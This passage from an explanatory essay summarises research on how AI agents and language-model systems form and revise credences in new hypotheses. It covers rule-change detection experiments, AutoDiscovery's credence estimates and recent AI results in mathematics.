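- **The full agent** had the graph and four monitors, which the paper calls dynamic behaviors. They looked for signs that the agent was stuck, that the order of the objects mattered, that the detector was unreliable, or that the rule had changed.

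A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the evidence for each of these possibilities from 0 to 10. If the score for a changed rule reached 6, the system told the agent that the rule appeared to have changed. It also added a fifth stage to the graph, with instructions to test the objects again. Alderete and colleagues call this restructuring the hypothesis space.

The next table divides up the 50 episodes that each agent played with the hard rule.

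| What happened | Plain | Graph | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered before the rule changed (always right) | 13 | 3 | 4 |
| Never activated the detector after the change (always wrong) | 7 | 14 | 3 |
| Activated it again and answered correctly | 22 | 31 | 41 |
| Activated it again and answered wrongly | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total correct** | **35** | **34** | **45** |

Alderete and colleagues conclude that the two components had different effects. Among episodes in which the agent activated the detector again, accuracy rose from 73.3 percent for the plain agent to 93.9 percent with the graph (p = 0.038) and 95.3 percent with both the graph and the monitors, so the graph accounts for 94 percent of the total gain. The monitors mainly stopped the agent from answering too soon, cutting the failures in the second row from 28 percent of episodes to 6 percent (p = 0.003).

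The graph alone didn't raise the total number of correct answers, because an agent that tested more thoroughly also triggered the change more often and then submitted the old rule. Adding the monitors raised the total from 34 to 45. By this measure, the monitors accounted for most of the improvement, although they may only be effective with the graph. No agent had monitors without a graph, so the experiment can't show whether a simple reminder to keep testing would have been enough.

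The 94 percent also comes from comparing different groups of episodes. It leaves out every episode in the second row, which Alderete and colleagues describe as cases where the agent saw no evidence of the change. But they sorted episodes by counting activations, so an agent that tried A and B again, saw the detector stay dark and gave up would also be counted in the second row, even though it had seen the evidence and failed to use it. They also introduced this way of sorting only after an early run had revealed the problem.

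All eight of the plain agent's wrong answers in the fourth row named all five objects. It had given up the old rule without a monitor prompting it, but it hadn't worked out which objects the new rule required. A language model can apparently think of a changed rule by itself when the evidence is strong enough. With the easy rule, this ability was nearly enough on its own. Over 110 episodes each, the plain agent was right 96 times, the graph agent 85 times and the full agent 98 times.

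In two other versions of the task, adding the right possibility didn't clearly help. When the correct objects activated the detector only 70 percent of the time, the relevant monitor flagged a possibly unreliable detector in 77 percent of episodes, but all three agents had similar accuracy, between 73 and 77 percent. The agent had the right hypothesis but no good way to tell a relevant object that had failed by chance from an irrelevant one. When the order of the objects mattered, the full agent succeeded in 30 percent of episodes and the plain one in 20 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.276).

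The designers wrote all four monitors in advance, so they had already thought of everything the agent could add. Alderete and colleagues acknowledge that "the set of possible restructurings is fixed at design time". The full agent resembles a monitor that considers tampering only when neither a leak nor a sensor fault explains an alarm. A plant designer can use this method for possibilities that are too unlikely to consider at every alarm, but it doesn't help with possibilities the designer has missed.

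### Asking a language model for the credence

AutoDiscovery, a system from the Allen Institute for AI, has a language model propose its own hypotheses about a dataset. The system writes a program to test each hypothesis and uses the results to decide what to investigate next. It favors hypotheses with surprising results, and to measure surprise it needs a credence in each hypothesis before the test.

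The system gets this credence by asking a language model several times whether the hypothesis is true. The model chooses from five answers, from "definitely false" to "definitely true", which count as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the average is the credence. The system asks again after the test, and a change of at least 0.3 counts as a surprise. The hypotheses are separate claims about the data, and several can be true together, so adding a new one doesn't lower the credence of the others, and the system doesn't need to preserve the ratios between their credences.

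Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, noticed that the system ignored its own discoveries when it set these credences. Suppose the system has found that the pressure drops on nights when the guard is away, and then proposes that it drops on Sunday nights, when the guard is always away. A model that isn't given the first result might assign this hypothesis a credence of 0.4 before the test and 0.9 after it, which counts as a surprise. A model that is given the first result might start at 0.8, so the second result would hardly be surprising. Neuroscience experts judged that earlier findings largely implied 13 of 44 supposed surprises, and social science experts judged the same of 8 of 32.

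Agarwal and colleagues showed the model the 25 most similar earlier findings before asking for its credence. In runs of 200 hypotheses, this reduced the number of surprises from about 85 to 53. The earlier findings removed 53.5 percent of the original surprises but sometimes misled the model, which created new surprises equal to 16 percent of the original number. Showing the model every earlier finding worked slightly less well and, in longer runs, used more than eight times as much text.

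When the system pursued surprise as measured by its improved credences, it found about as many real surprises as before. It found more only when Agarwal and colleagues changed how it chose its next hypothesis. The new version skipped hypotheses that earlier findings already bore heavily on, favored those least like what it had tested, and removed duplicates. It found about 41 more surprises per run of 500, a 31 percent increase. Just removing duplicates from the original system produced roughly half that increase.

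A surprise here is a change in the opinion of one language model, GPT-5 mini, so more surprises don't necessarily mean more scientific progress. Bao and colleagues tested such opinions by having scientists rate hypotheses based on the scientists' own papers, then comparing the ratings with those of language models. The models agreed only weakly with the experts and gave nearly every idea a score in the upper middle of the scale, while the experts rated weak ideas harshly. The models also rated hypotheses from language models as more novel than the scientists' own. Because of these biases and their readiness to accept a user's suggestions, language models are a doubtful source of the low credences that most new hypotheses deserve.

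### Have AI systems had new ideas of their own?

Agents in these experiments mostly selected or recombined possibilities that their designers or training data had supplied. Results for more original ideas are mixed.

In July 2026, researchers reported that AI agents could do the engineering in AI research but struggled with other critical parts of it. A second model, run with different software, failed in the same ways.

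AI has had more success in mathematics. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős had made in 1946. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that the model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. These ideas were already known. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck says the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". In the same article, the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood suggests that people had made little progress because they believed the conjecture was true. Similarly, Quanta Magazine describes an AI finding an object that an influential 1996 paper had asserted couldn't exist. In both cases, mathematicians had already considered the possibility but given it too little credence.

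AI may have done better in mathematics partly because ideas there are quicker to test. A mathematical argument either works or doesn't, and a computer can check a formal version of it, whereas testing a new training method takes expensive experiments with noisy results. The comparison is also uneven because OpenAI announced a success, and we don't know how many other problems its model tried.

### What credence did the newcomers get?

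Most of these systems managed without any rule for credence in a new possibility.

| System | Where the newcomer comes from | What it starts with |
|---|---|---|
| Halpern, Rong and Saxena | An "explore" action | The highest possible reward, until the agent has tried it often enough |
| Innes and Lascarides | An expert | Credence 0.1 of influencing each known variable, with the old ratios kept |
| Zhu and colleagues | Arrival in an unknown state | The average value of the known states |
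| Alderete and colleagues | Monitors written in advance | A score from 0 to 10, which decides only whether to add it |
| Agarwal and colleagues | A language model | A credence from the model's own answers, informed by earlier findings |

Only Innes and Lascarides used the ratio rule, and none of these experiments compared it with a rule that allows the ratios to change. The other systems didn't need such a rule because they could easily test a new possibility many times. An agent that can return to a state a thousand times, or put the same objects back on a detector, soon corrects a bad starting value. The monitor may have only one alarm and one guard, in which case its initial credence in tampering largely determines what it does.
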